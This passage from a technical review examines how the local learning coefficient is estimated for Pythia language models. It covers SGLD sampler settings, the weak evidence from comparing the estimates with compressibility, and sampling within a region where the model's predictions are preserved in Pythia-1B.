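These procedures are good at detecting broken chains, but they don't identify the right settings. A strong pull toward the starting weights and a low nβ make almost any trace level off quickly, because the loss then has little influence on where the weights go. A search for stable traces therefore favours settings that make the estimate less sensitive to the geometry of the loss. A trace can also look level when the weights have settled along the steep directions but are still spreading along the flat ones.

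Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings which behave well at the end of training can make chains diverge at earlier checkpoints. If the same settings are used for the whole curve, they have to work at the most difficult checkpoint. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* leaves open how robust its selection process is and how best to tune the settings.

### The settings used for Pythia

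Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300, nβ = 30, 4 chains and batches of 32 sequences for every size of Pythia. The last two columns of the table are calculated for plain SGLD in a direction where the loss is flat. The first gives the settling time, 2/(sγ), and the second gives the variance at the end of the chain as a share of the long-run limit set by γ.

| Model size | Step size | Steps per chain | Settling time (steps) | Share of full variance |
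|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 10⁻³ | 200 | 7 | 100% |
| 31M, 70M | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 22 | 100% |
| 160M, 410M | 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 67 | over 99% |
| 1B, 1.4B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 222 | 59% |
| 2.8B | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 667 | 26% |
| 6.9B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 2,222 | 9% |

With plain SGLD, then, a chain would run for about 30 settling times in the smallest model but less than a twentieth of one in the largest. More generally, a direction with curvature μ settles in about 2/(s(nβμ + γ)) steps. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, only directions with a curvature above about 210 would settle within 100 steps. In the other directions, the estimate would depend on when the chain stopped.

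Urdshals and colleagues used preconditioned SGLD, which divides the step size by √v + *a*, the weight's typical gradient plus a small constant. In a large model, the gradients of single weights are tiny. If the whole gradient has length 1 and is spread evenly over 6.9 billion weights, each weight's gradient is about 0.000012, so the constant *a* largely determines the step size. With *a* = 0.001, the value in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, the steps would be about 1,000 times larger than the nominal step size, and flat directions would settle in two or three steps. With *a* = 0.1, they would need about 220 steps, so 100 steps would not be enough.

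Urdshals and colleagues do not list the constant *a* among their settings. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* found that the sampler's quality was insensitive to *a* within a certain range, but it found this in a deep linear network. The nominal step sizes therefore can't show whether the chains for Pythia-6.9B settled. The example of other large models can't show this either. For their 9-billion-parameter reward model, Wang and colleagues used a step size 30 times smaller and chains 30 times longer, so the product of the two is the same.

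These settings make comparisons between model sizes unreliable. From the smallest model to the largest, the step size falls by a factor of 333 and the number of steps is halved. If the overall gradient had the same length in both models, each weight's gradient would be about 22 times smaller in the larger one. Preconditioning could then make up for a factor of 22 at most, so the actual steps would still be at least 15 times smaller.

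The same γ also gives a larger neighbourhood in a larger model. Each unconstrained weight has a standard deviation of 0.058 in both models, but the total distance from the checkpoint grows with the square root of the number of weights, so it is about 22 times larger at 6.9 billion parameters than at 14 million. A higher estimate for one model could therefore come from the model itself, the chain or the size of the neighbourhood.

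Urdshals and colleagues focus on comparing checkpoints of a single model, because the architecture, step size and chain length are the same at every checkpoint.

### Why are the estimates only in the hundreds?

Urdshals and colleagues report estimates on the order of hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. They call these values unrealistic and list them among the serious problems with current practice.

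The threshold γ/nβ, which is 10 at these settings, explains much of this. A direction with curvature 10 adds 0.25 to the estimate, half its true contribution of 1/2. A direction with curvature 1 adds 0.045, and one with curvature 0.01 adds 0.0005. An estimate of 200 could therefore come from 400 very steep directions and nothing else, or from a total curvature of 4,000 spread thinly over all 6.9 billion weights. In the second case, the true LLC would be in the billions.

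A toy example shows that such a shortfall can be mistaken for degeneracy. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* estimated the LLC of polynomial regression, where the true value is half the number of coefficients. The estimates were below this value and fell further when the inputs x covered a shorter interval. Two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval, yet the paper suggests that the shorter interval creates degeneracy because different polynomials could agree on it.

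The soft count is a better explanation. If x is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x¹⁰ by 1 raises the average squared error by only about 5 × 10⁻⁸. With γ = 1, this coefficient therefore has almost no effect on the sampler's estimate, even though the data determine it.

The loss also limits how high the Pythia estimates can go. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 200 means that the sampled models' loss per token is about 6.7 higher than the checkpoint's, so the probability they give the correct next token is roughly 800 times lower on a geometric average. If a checkpoint had a loss of 2.5 and its sampled models gave every token the same probability, the estimate would be about 250.

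This also casts doubt on the soft count, which assumes that the loss is quadratic throughout the region the chain visits. If the estimate is 200, the chain has gone far enough to ruin most of the model's predictions, and the quadratic formula is unlikely to be accurate there. The formula still explains why gentle directions contribute little, but an estimate of 200 can't be converted into a reliable number of directions. (In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that standard localization lets weights move by several times their own size.)

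### Temperature as a resolution dial

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates change with nβ. In principle, the choice should not matter much, because a larger nβ reduces the average loss increase, and the estimator then multiplies that increase by nβ. One explanation for the change is Chen and Murfet's argument that nβ controls the resolution of the estimate.

Their proof compares the real data with a simplified version that lacks the weakest modes (patterns), such as rare pairs of tokens. A pair's strength is the square root of its probability. They imagine two chains that start at the same checkpoint and receive identical noise, one using gradients from the real data and the other from the simplified data.

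The pull towards the checkpoint brings the two chains together, while curvature can drive them apart. If the pull wins in every direction, the gap between them stays bounded. With a constant step size, the two LLC estimates then differ, with high probability, by less than about

nβ·Q·A / (γ/nβ − M) + 2nβ·B

Here A and B bound how much the gradient and the loss change when the weak modes are removed, Q is the steepest slope the chains encounter, and M is the largest curvature. The result requires M to be below γ/nβ and the batches to be large. Chen and Murfet call the large-batch requirement a weakness of their treatment, since the point of SGLD is to use small batches.

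In an invented example with nβ = 10, γ = 300, Q = 10, M = 20 and A = B = 0.01, the limit is 0.3, so the sampler's results could hardly differ between the two datasets. nβ multiplies both terms, so it controls the resolution at which the sampler distinguishes datasets. Keeping the same limit at a higher nβ requires a smaller A and B, and therefore a simplified dataset that retains more of the weak modes.

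The argument implies that two estimates of the same checkpoint may differ because one used a higher nβ, and that both may be accurate at different resolutions. It also makes a low estimate less concerning, since the sampler would not have detected the rarest patterns anyway.

The theorem does not rule out errors from stopping chains too early, because it compares two outputs of the same sampler, and both can be equally far from what a perfect sampler would return. It also gives only an upper limit on the difference between those outputs, so it shows that weak modes can be safe to ignore, but not that raising nβ would make the estimate pick them up.

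The condition on curvature is also hard to meet. At the settings of Urdshals and colleagues, the curvature would have to stay below 10 everywhere the chains go. Chen and Murfet suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit at their own settings from 30 to 120, but they say this would not help if the curvature were orders of magnitude larger. In the 3-million-parameter language model, the curvature peaked at about 5,000.

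If the condition holds, every direction contributes less than 1/4 to the estimate, even a direction that the data determine completely. The theorem therefore covers only estimates that substantially undercount the constrained directions.

### Do fixed settings make checkpoints comparable?

Urdshals and colleagues say their key assumption is that temperature does not confound comparisons between checkpoints if the settings stay the same throughout training. Holding the settings fixed is clearly better than retuning them at each step. But the model's weights and gradients change in size during training, so estimates made with the same settings can measure different things at different checkpoints.

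The size of the weights affects the estimate because the pull from γ depends on the absolute distance a weight moves. Suppose training doubles a group of weights, and a later normalisation step cancels the effect on the output. Moving one of these weights by a given distance now changes the output half as much, so the curvature falls to a quarter. If the curvature in one direction was 10, it falls to 2.5, and that direction's contribution to the estimate falls from 0.25 to 0.1, although the true LLC is unchanged.

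Urdshals and colleagues had a similar problem when they added equal amounts of random noise to all the weights. The amount of noise a checkpoint could tolerate had no simple relationship to its LLC estimate, and they suspect changing weight magnitudes are part of the reason. Ji and colleagues reduce this problem in their local measurements by expressing each displacement relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix.

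The preconditioner uses gradient size to set the steps, so if the gradients halve between two checkpoints, the steps can double. This would have little effect on a chain that has time to settle. In a chain that is still spreading, the variance in flat directions would also double, and so would those directions' contribution to the estimate.

The falling loss can also make the estimated LLC rise. In the extreme case, the sampled models would guess uniformly whatever the checkpoint. The estimate would then be 30 × (10.8 − L), where L is the checkpoint's loss, and the LLC curve would be the loss curve turned upside down. Nobody has shown that this happens in Pythia, but estimates in the hundreds are close enough to that limit that the possibility is worth ruling out.

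Experiments on small models give some support to both sides. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, a higher nβ seems to have shifted or flattened the fall in the estimate, so changing the settings can alter the shape of a curve as well as its height.

The results for their regression transformer are more encouraging. The curvature of its loss began to decrease around step 20,000 while the LLC estimate was still rising, and began to increase again around step 120,000 while the estimate was falling. So with fixed sampler settings, the estimate was evidently not just following the overall curvature of the loss.

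Repeating part of the curve with nβ and γ changed severalfold would directly test the fixed-settings assumption for the large Pythia models. For Pythia-6.9B, running ten checkpoints at three other combinations of nβ and γ would take about 105 GPU-hours, a fifth of the time needed for a full curve. If the rises and pauses stayed at the same training steps, the assumption would have real support.

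## Do the Pythia estimates agree with an independent measure of complexity?

No Pythia model has a known true LLC, so researchers can only check the estimates against other quantities that should move with them. Urdshals and colleagues chose compressibility, meaning how coarsely one can store a model's weights before its predictions get much worse. A model with a low LLC should compress well, because the data leave its weights a lot of freedom and storing them coarsely should do little harm. In an October 2025 preprint, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, they report a close and sometimes linear relationship between LLC estimates and compressibility. They present it as an independent check on estimates for models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

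### From the coefficient to a length in bits

The link comes from the minimum description length principle, which measures a model's complexity by the number of bits needed to transmit it. Suppose a sender wants to transmit n texts to a receiver who has the same network architecture but not the trained weights. The sender first transmits a description of the trained model, then the texts, encoded using the model's predictions. A text to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a better model shortens the encoded texts, but describing the model more precisely takes more bits.

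Classical theory assumes that every setting of the weights gives different predictions, and the best description then takes about ½ log₂ n bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues drop this assumption and use a finite list of representative models, chosen so that every model the architecture can express makes predictions within a tolerance ε of a representative's. If the weight settings within ε of a representative fill a fraction V(ε) of weight space, its code takes −log₂ V(ε) bits, so representatives that fill more of the space get shorter codes. At the best tolerance, about 1/n, the description takes about λ log₂ n bits, the same penalty as in the free-energy formula.

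More exactly, they prove that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal message length by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where m is again the multiplicity. In an invented model with 1,000 weights and λ = 200, describing the model for a million texts takes about 4,000 bits. If the data determined every weight, λ would be 500 and the description would take about 10,000.

The theorem assumes that the texts are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces their true distribution exactly. No language model meets the second condition. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window as one example to address the first, but they still call the independence assumption a severe weakness for applications to language.

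The theorem also doesn't cover the usual way to compress a network, which is to round its weights. For that, they offer a less formal argument. Suppose each of the d weights can take only values on a grid with spacing h. Rounding then confines the model to a small cell of volume about h^d around the trained weights. If this cell is no larger than the region with excess loss below ε, whose volume is about ε^λ, rounding should raise the loss by no more than ε. Setting the two volumes equal gives the number of bits each weight needs:

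b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

For the invented model, a tolerance of 0.01 requires 0.2 × 6.64 = 1.3 bits per weight, or about 2.5 grid values. If λ were 500, the same tolerance would require 3.3 bits per weight, or 10 grid values.

### Where the rounding argument is weak

A cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the low-loss region. With the loss (u + v)², the low-loss region is a long, thin strip. At ε = 0.0001, its area is about 0.01 (leaving out constants), the same as that of a square cell with sides of 0.1. But at the corner where u and v are both 0.05, the excess loss is 0.01, or 100 times the tolerance. A clever code could use the free space along the strip, but ordinary rounding treats each weight separately, so it also moves the model in the steep direction.

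The formula also leaves out the constant c from the volume law. This omission is harmless when ε is tiny, but it can matter a lot at a practical tolerance. If the loss were 100 times as steeply curved in every direction, each weight would need a grid ten times finer, which takes 3.3 more bits per weight, but λ would not change.

In their main experiments, Urdshals and colleagues used ε = 0.5, so log₂(1/ε) is 1. Since λ is at most d/2, the formula predicts at most half a bit per weight. By their count, even the coarsest usable grid takes 2 bits per weight. At this tolerance, most of the bits must therefore come from terms that the formula omits. The experiments can test whether compressibility rises and falls with the LLC estimate, but not whether the formula predicts the right number of bits.

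### How the compression tests worked

The compression tests used the same nine Pythia sizes and range of checkpoints as the LLC estimates, so they don't cover the first 2,000 steps.

The main test used quantization, which replaces each weight with the nearest value on an evenly spaced grid. The grid runs from −m to m (here m is a clipping limit, not the multiplicity) and has n_q − 1 values, including zero. Weights outside this range become −m or m. For example, with n_q = 8 and m = 0.3, the allowed values are −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so a weight of 0.14 becomes 0.1 and one of 0.52 becomes 0.3. A lower m gives a finer grid but distorts more of the large weights, so the researchers searched for the m that gave the lowest loss for each n_q.

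They then found the critical n_q, the smallest n_q that raises the loss by no more than 0.5. A higher critical n_q means a less compressible model. They chose 0.5 because the loss starts to climb steeply around this value as the grid gets coarser. An increase of 0.5 is large, equivalent to cutting the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 40%. Other tolerances gave curves of much the same shape.

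They also tried three other ways of damaging the weights:

- Factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million entries, and keeping its 512 strongest components halves that number. The experimenters factorized selected layers, avoiding the first, the last and any two in a row.
- Noise adds a random number to every weight. Absolute noise has the same typical size for all weights, while relative noise is proportional to each weight.
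- Pruning removes attention heads at random. Here they retrained the damaged model for 1,000 steps and recorded the lowest training loss it reached.

### What the comparison found

| Method | What they compared with the LLC estimate | Result as the estimate rises |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, best m | Critical n_q | Rises, with linear fits of R² ≥ 0.98 over selected checkpoints |
| Quantization, m set to the largest weight | Critical n_q | Rises, but with worse linear fits |
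| Factorization | Smallest fraction of parameters kept | Mostly rises, but flattens late in training for Pythia-6.9B |
| Relative noise | Largest tolerable noise | Mostly falls, as expected |
| Absolute noise | Largest tolerable noise | No simple relationship |
| Pruning | Nothing | Loss curves too irregular for a comparison |

R² is the share of the variation in critical n_q that a straight line accounts for, so 0.98 is a very close fit. The fit is also evidence that four chains of 100 steps give a repeatable signal at 6.9 billion parameters, because the points would not lie so close to a line if sampling noise had dominated the estimates.

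The cruder version of quantization sets m to the largest weight in the model, so a few extreme weights can make the grid coarser for all the others. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that the optimized version gives better fits because it probes the loss closer to the trained weights. That may be right, but then the strength of the linear relationship depends on the compression method as well as on the model.

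The flattening under factorization is a more serious exception because it occurs in the largest model. Late in the training of Pythia-6.9B, the LLC estimate kept rising, but the fraction of parameters the model needed did not. The experimenters point out that the loss for these checkpoints starts to climb steeply only after it has risen by 1 to 1.5, so 0.5 may be the wrong tolerance to use. Factorization is uninformative for the smallest models because most of their parameters are in the token tables, which the experimenters did not factorize, so the fraction kept is always close to 1.

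Pruning provides no evidence either way. The method picks heads at random, and heads differ a lot in importance, which may be why the curves are so uneven.

### Both quantities rise during training

The main objection to the linear fits is that the LLC estimate and the critical n_q both increase during training. Any two quantities that rise smoothly over the same checkpoints will be strongly correlated, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

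Suppose there are six checkpoints, with the step number doubling from 2,000 to 64,000, and that between successive checkpoints one quantity rises by a fixed amount and another rises by 15%. A straight line relating the two has an R² of 0.99, although neither was calculated from the other. Their rank correlation is exactly 1, as it is for any two quantities that rise at every checkpoint.

Urdshals and colleagues also plot critical n_q against the training step and find curves similar to those for the LLC. They say this is expected, since the LLC estimate rises with the step. But then the step number, which requires no sampling, may predict compressibility about as well as the LLC estimate does. They do not report a fit that compares the two predictors.

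The linear fits also leave out some checkpoints. The plots show the omitted points in a fainter shade, but the preprint gives no rule for omitting them. Most smooth curves have a stretch that is nearly straight, and a fit to that stretch will have a high R². The fits therefore show that each model has a linear range, which is a weaker result than a linear relationship throughout training.

The nine model sizes are not independent tests because they share one data order. If some feature of that order pushes both quantities up, it will do so in every model. Comparing sizes at the same training step would avoid the common trend, but the sampler settings differ between sizes.

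Ji and colleagues provide a measure of how much a common trend can contribute to a correlation in Pythia-1B. For each of 144 components, they tracked across training how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in the component's weights and how much the predictions change when the component's output is removed. The median rank correlation between the two was 0.59, but only 0.15 after adjusting for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

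They also correlated the changes from one checkpoint to the next, which removes a steady upward trend. With the same adjustments, the median correlation was 0.51. But when they replaced each component's own removal effect with the median effect across all components, the correlation was still 0.50, which means much of the agreement came from changes shared across the whole model. These results are for single components on a bracket-matching task, so we can't use them to estimate how far the correlation between LLC estimates and critical n_q would fall. But they show that adjusting for the trend can change the conclusion, and that correlating changes may not be enough on its own.

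### Levels or bits?

The formula predicts that the number of bits per weight, log₂ n_q, rises linearly with λ, so n_q should rise exponentially. In their introduction, Urdshals and colleagues describe a linear relationship between λ and compressibility in bits, but the fits they report use n_q itself.

Over a short range, a linear relationship between the LLC and n_q is hard to distinguish from one between the LLC and log₂ n_q. If log₂ n_q were exactly linear in the LLC and n_q doubled over the range of the fit, a straight line through n_q would still have an R² of 0.992. If n_q quadrupled, the R² would be 0.969. An R² of 0.98 is therefore compatible with either relationship over a modest range, and comparing both fits on the same points would be easy.

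The slope is a bigger problem for the formula. In a model with a billion weights, raising n_q from 20 to 22 takes 0.14 more bits per weight. At ε = 0.5, the formula requires λ to rise by about 140 million to account for this increase. The Pythia estimates are only in the hundreds, so either they capture a tiny part of any change in λ, or critical n_q rises mostly for reasons other than λ, or both.

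### Could curvature explain the agreement?

Curvature is an obvious candidate for one of those other reasons. If the loss is quadratic and the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, rounding to a grid with spacing Δ raises the loss by about Δ²T/24 on average, where T is the total curvature. The critical n_q is therefore roughly proportional to m√T. The number of flat directions does not appear in this expression, because moving in a flat direction leaves the loss unchanged and moving in a steep one raises it by the same amount however many flat ones there are.

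The LLC estimate is also roughly proportional to T when the pull towards the checkpoint dominates and the slope is small. If T doubled over training while m stayed the same, n_q would rise by about 41%, and a linear fit between n_q and the estimate would have an R² of 0.998. So the linear fits could appear even if the number of constrained directions never changed. Urdshals and colleagues emphasise that degeneracy, not curvature, dominates compressibility. This holds in the limit of very small tolerances, but a loss increase of 0.5 is far from that limit.

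However, the results for absolute noise count against the simplest version of this explanation. Under the same assumptions, noise with standard deviation σ raises the loss by σ²T/2. If total curvature were the whole explanation, tolerance to absolute noise should follow the LLC estimate at least as closely as tolerance to quantization does, but it does not.

One difference between the two tests is that critical n_q depends on the grid spacing relative to the range of the weights. If training doubled both the clipping limit m and n_q, the spacing would hardly change. Growth in the weights could therefore raise critical n_q even if the model tolerated the same absolute rounding error as before. This would also be consistent with the expected result appearing under relative noise but not absolute noise. Reporting the critical spacing Δ alongside n_q would show how much of the relationship comes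 from the range of the weights. The preprint does not include total curvature, which would also be worth measuring at the same checkpoints.

### What a stronger test would hold fixed

The best comparison would use models of the same size at the same training step, with the same sampler settings. The two versions of each original Pythia size, trained with and without near-duplicates, already form such a pair. If the LLC estimate measures complexity, the version with the higher estimate at a given step should also have the higher critical n_q. For Pythia-6.9B, sampling ten checkpoints of each version would take about 70 GPU-hours. The difference between versions may be small, so the estimates would need to be repeated to see whether it exceeds the sampling noise. Training more copies from different random starting weights would give more pairs but take much more compute.

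With the existing data, one could test whether adding the LLC estimate to a model that includes training step, loss and weight size improves its predictions of critical n_q. The checkpoints should be chosen before fitting the model. It would also help to predict critical n_q at checkpoints outside the range used for the fit, where two unrelated rising curves are more likely to diverge.

The formula can also be tested at a single checkpoint, without sampling. It implies that halving the tolerance should add λ/d bits per weight, and the omitted constant does not affect this difference. For ordinary rounding with a quadratic loss, halving the tolerance should instead add about half a bit per weight, whatever λ is. Urdshals and colleagues already measured critical n_q at three tolerances, so they could check which prediction is closer. A result near half a bit would suggest that quantization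 is a poor test of the LLC, even if the estimates were accurate.

The LLC estimate departs from a smooth rise in the three smallest models, and the checkpoints where this happens may be the most informative. At step 90,000, the estimate for Pythia-14M is very large, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. Their quantization procedure also fails at that step for both Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M. If it fails because no grid they tried keeps the loss increase below 0.5, the two measures agree at a point where the common trend can't explain the agreement. But the search for the best clipping limit may have failed instead. The linear fits also exclude these checkpoints.

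## What do the sampled weights measure in a one-billion-parameter model?

Ji and colleagues examined what kind of models the sampler passes through while estimating the LLC of Pythia-1B. Comparing LLC estimates with compressibility does not show this. They measured how far the chains moved the weights and how much the predictions changed. Under ordinary settings, every chain they checked ended at a model that no longer behaved like the checkpoint. They then built a second measurement whose draws stay close to the checkpoint, and tested whether it contains any information beyond the curvature of the loss.

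### A task with a known mechanism

The model reads a string of nested brackets of four types and must predict the next closing bracket. After "( [", for example, the only correct closing bracket is "]". Pythia-1B learned this only as a by-product of training on ordinary text and code. At the final checkpoint, its top prediction is correct at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket comes next. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

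Ji and colleagues chose brackets because the correct algorithm is known, so they could work out how the model solves the task without using any geometry. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one feed-forward layer, for a total of 144 components. By switching components off and restoring them, they identified 26 that carry out most of the task in five stages: reading the current bracket, tracking which brackets are open, retrieving the type of the latest open one, converting it to a closing bracket, and shaping the final prediction.

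To check the second stage, they removed the directions that represent the open brackets from the outputs of the components that write them. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. When they instead removed the same number of random directions, accuracy stayed between 58.4% and 62.6%. The circuit is therefore a reasonably reliable reference for judging the geometric measurements.

### The region where predictions are preserved

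If a sampled model's predictions are quite different from the checkpoint's, its loss reflects how well a damaged model performs, not how much freedom the checkpoint's weights have. The definition of the LLC avoids this problem by taking a limit, but a sampler works at a finite distance from the checkpoint. Before this study, nobody working with models of this size had set a maximum for that distance.

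Ji and colleagues count a weight setting as inside their region if it meets these conditions:

- The divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and the altered model's is at most 0.02 nats (the unit of the loss when logarithms are natural).
- The loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, and accuracy by at most two percentage points.
- No weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size, meaning the root mean square of its entries.

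The first two conditions must also hold a quarter of the way and halfway from the checkpoint to the new setting, and over all positions, not just the closing brackets. The exact thresholds are a matter of choice, but the chains missed them by so much that somewhat looser thresholds would have given the same result.

### How far the chains moved

Ji and colleagues first ran plain SGLD for every component and checkpoint. They then examined five single components and the full model more closely at four checkpoints, running two chains in each of these 24 cases. They repeated these runs with settings from the devinterp library (γ = 100 and nβ = 636 or 1,700), and with a very strong pull towards the checkpoint. The last column of the table gives the full model's loss on closing brackets at the final checkpoint. This loss starts at 1.38.

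| Settings | Step size | Median displacement, in typical weight sizes | Chains ending inside the region | Full-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep, nβ = 1.77 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Library, nβ = 636 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Library, nβ = 1,700 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.12 |
| Library, nβ = 636 | 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Library, nβ = 1,700 | 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 7.24 |
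| Strong pull, γ = 10⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The displacements come almost entirely from the injected noise. Each SGLD update adds noise with a standard deviation of √s to every weight, where s is the step size. The noise terms are independent, so after t updates their sum has a standard deviation of about √(st) if nothing pulls the weight back. For one attention head in the sweep, s = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and t = 160, which gives 0.063. A typical weight in these matrices has a magnitude of only about 0.024. The median displacement is the same at the library's two values of nβ because nβ changes the force from the loss, which has little effect on how far the weights move.

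In the sweep, the gradient term in each update was about 100,000 times smaller than the noise, and the pull towards the checkpoint was smaller still. Ji and colleagues also reran the chains with identical noise but no gradient. The full model's loss at the final checkpoint was 11.59 without the gradient and 10.56 with it. Guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the noise alone left the model worse than a uniform guess, and the gradient reversed a little of the increase in loss that the noise caused.

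Over a whole chain, the gradient can outweigh the noise in the few directions that affect the loss most, even though noise accounts for nearly all the distance covered. The noise is spread over all directions, whereas the gradient points in a single one. An attention head has about 2.1 million weights, so the noise along any one direction is about 1,450 times smaller than the total. The gradient's effect also builds up over many steps because its direction stays roughly the same, while the noise keeps changing direction.

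### Why the library settings gave negative estimates

Under the library settings, the gradient was at least 100 times stronger relative to the noise, and sampling mostly trained the model further. In 21 to 24 of the 24 cases, depending on the settings, the average loss along the chain fell below the checkpoint's, which made the LLC estimate negative. At the smaller step size, the median estimate was −172 for nβ = 636 and −544 for nβ = 1,700. At the larger step size, the full model and the feed-forward layers diverged.

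The choice of loss helps explain this. It includes only positions where a closing bracket comes next, although an opening bracket would also be legal at 89% of them. A chain can lower this loss by making closing brackets more likely everywhere, even if this worsens predictions that the loss does not measure. Even the final checkpoint is therefore far from a minimum of this loss. In the library runs with nβ = 636 and the smaller step size, the full model's loss fell from 1.38 to 0.81. Across the 24 cases, the predictions on closing brackets diverged from the checkpoint's by a median of 1.56 nats, nearly 80 times the limit for the region, so a low loss does not guarantee that the sampled model still works like the original.

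Restricted estimates can also turn negative in far smaller models. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), the sampler gave a stable estimate of 116.7 for a small network that had grokked. When only the weights of a single dead unit could vary, it gave a negative value, and no settings fixed this. Settings locked in advance also failed on a variant with a different activation function, where the estimate was 157 ± 57 and the chains disagreed.

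### Why a stronger pull does not solve the problem

The long-run spread of an unconstrained weight is 1/√γ. Keeping this spread to 5% of a typical weight, or about 0.0012, requires γ to be about 7 × 10⁵. The library value is 100, and the sweep used values of γ between 0.012 and 0.1.

A pull this strong holds the chains in place. At γ = 10⁶, all 48 ended inside the region, and the full model's loss rose only to 1.41. But the loss then has almost no influence on where the weights go. At γ = 7 × 10⁵, the threshold curvature γ/nβ is about 1,100 at nβ = 636 and about 400,000 at the sweep's nβ of 1.77. The draws follow the prior, which is the bell curve that the pull defines around the checkpoint. A computer can sample from that curve directly, so there is no benefit to running a chain.

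Raising nβ instead would, in principle, also keep the predictions close to the checkpoint's, because a perfect sampler's average excess loss is λ/(nβ). If λ were 100 million, holding this loss to 0.02 nats would require an nβ of 5 billion. Watanabe's rule gives about 11 billion for Pythia's 300 billion training tokens, which is more than enough. But SGLD can't run at such a large nβ. Even a direction with a curvature of 1 would require a step size below 10⁻⁹, and at that step size the flat directions would take an enormous number of steps to explore.

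### Measuring inside the region

Ji and colleagues therefore dropped the chain for their main measurements. They drew one component's weights directly from a normal distribution whose standard deviation was a fraction r of each matrix's typical size, and excluded any draw outside the region. For each component, they used 128 random directions with both signs, giving 256 draws. In a panel of 33 components, all 256 draws stayed inside the region for 99.96% of component–checkpoint pairs at r = 0.025, but for only 52% at r = 0.2.

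The LLC estimate comes from weighting each draw by e^(−τK), where τ plays the role of nβ and K is the draw's divergence from the checkpoint's predictions. K is used instead of the loss so that no estimate can be negative. The weighting works only at fairly small τ, because at larger values a handful of draws get nearly all the weight.

For larger τ, Ji and colleagues used the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how fast the predictions change as the weights move in each direction. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures μ of the divergence. If the divergence were exactly quadratic, the LLC estimate would be the usual soft count of steep directions with 1/r² in place of γ, or ½ · Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ). This depends on τ and r only through the product τr², so the eigenvalues would be enough to calculate the estimate at every temperature without sampling. The full matrix for one feed-forward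 layer would have about 10¹⁵ entries, so they instead estimated the distribution of its eigenvalues, the Fisher spectrum, from the matrix's effect on a few random vectors. They did this for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints.

That leaves the error in the quadratic formula. Averaging the divergence over a displacement and its opposite cancels every odd-order term, so the first correction is quartic, growing with the fourth power of the distance. Halving the distance divides the quadratic part by 4 and the quartic part by 16. Subtracting four times the half-distance value from the full-distance value therefore cancels the quadratic part exactly and leaves three quarters of the quartic part.

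### Does the estimate add anything to curvature?

Inside the region, the estimate adds almost no information beyond the Fisher spectrum. At r = 0.025, the average divergence matched the quadratic approximation to within 0.04% in the median case. At the highest temperature setting that Ji and colleagues checked by sampling, τr² = 10⁴, the quartic correction was 0.032% of the estimate in the median case and below 0.33% in nine cases out of ten.

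The correction grows with distance, averaging 2.4% at r = 0.2 and 9.5% at r = 0.4. A separate test sampled seven components with a more careful method that uses exact gradients and can reject moves. At r = 0.4 and τ = 1,000, one early feed-forward layer at step 2,000 gave an estimate 44% above the quadratic prediction, although the chains for that layer had by then left the region. So the sampler measures something other than curvature, but mainly at distances where the model has already changed.

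At the final checkpoint, the same group also ran a Metropolis sampler, which accepts or rejects each proposed move, on all 144 components. The estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace (the total curvature) did, with a rank correlation of 0.997. This agreement is largely expected, because they used τr² = 10, where few directions are steep enough to saturate and the formula reduces to τr² times half the trace. The eight heads of the first layer, which have 16.8 million weights in total, had a joint estimate of only 3.9.

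At larger τr², the estimate stops following the trace and behaves more like a count of constrained directions. That count still depends only on the Fisher spectrum, so a sampled estimate can be more informative than total curvature but contains no information beyond a full list of curvatures.

The spectrum also helps explain why LLC estimates depend so much on temperature. If a component had 1,000 steep directions and the rest were nearly flat, the estimate would stay close to 500 over a wide range of temperatures. Ji and colleagues found no such gap between steep and flat directions. The count of steep directions kept growing by a factor of about four with each tenfold increase in τr² up to 10⁶, and faster beyond that. At their median ratios, a head with a Fisher trace of 0.1 would have an estimate of about 0.5 at τr² = 10, 2,000 at 10⁶ and over 100,000 at 10⁸. The maximum, half the number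 of weights, is about a million. Because the estimate keeps rising with τr² over this range, none of these values is the natural one to report as the head's complexity.

The true LLC may still depend on more than curvature. Ji and colleagues prove that a component's LLC is half the number of independent constraints on its weights, but only if that number stays constant near the checkpoint. Restricting the sampler to one component can break this condition. Suppose the excess loss is (y + x²)², with x in one component and y in another. The two weights together have an LLC of 1/2. With y frozen at zero, the loss becomes x⁴, which has no curvature at the minimum but an LLC of 1/4. If Pythia's components contain many such directions, they might affect the estimates only at temperatures where the existing samplers no longer work reliably. In the seven-component test, most convergence failures occurred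 at τ of 10⁵ or more, or in feed-forward layers at r = 0.4.

### Does local geometry show which components matter?

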